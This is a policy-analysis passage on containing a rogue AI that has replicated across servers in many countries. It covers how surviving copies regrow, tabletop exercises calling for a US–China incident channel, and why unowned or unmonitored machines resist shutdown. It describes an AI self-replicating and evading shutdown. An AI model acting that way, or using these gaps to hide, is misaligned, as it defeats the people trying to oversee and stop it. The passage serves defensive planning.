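A few countries that act slowly can undo the work of the rest. Suppose 1,000 copies are spread evenly across 40 countries, and 30 of those countries remove all of theirs within a day. The other ten still have 250 copies between them. If those double twice, the total is back to 1,000.

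Players in all four runs of the Smith and colleagues exercise wanted a back channel to China for dealing with a rogue AI, set up before a crisis so that both sides would be familiar with the threat. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Such a channel could help one government convince the other that an attack was an accident, but it does not by itself oblige either side to disconnect a server or let foreign investigators examine it.

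If nobody knows who owns a server, responders can ask the company that hosts it or provides its internet connection to cut it off. The company might be able to do so without identifying the customer, though this could also disconnect other customers who share the same address. This approach is most likely to work with large cloud companies. But running a model takes much less computing power than training one, so Colgan and colleagues expect the places that could run a rogue AI to be smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites where developers train models. A university department or small business might have a forgotten machine with a suitable chip that nobody monitors, and the people there may not know who is supposed to answer a shutdown order.
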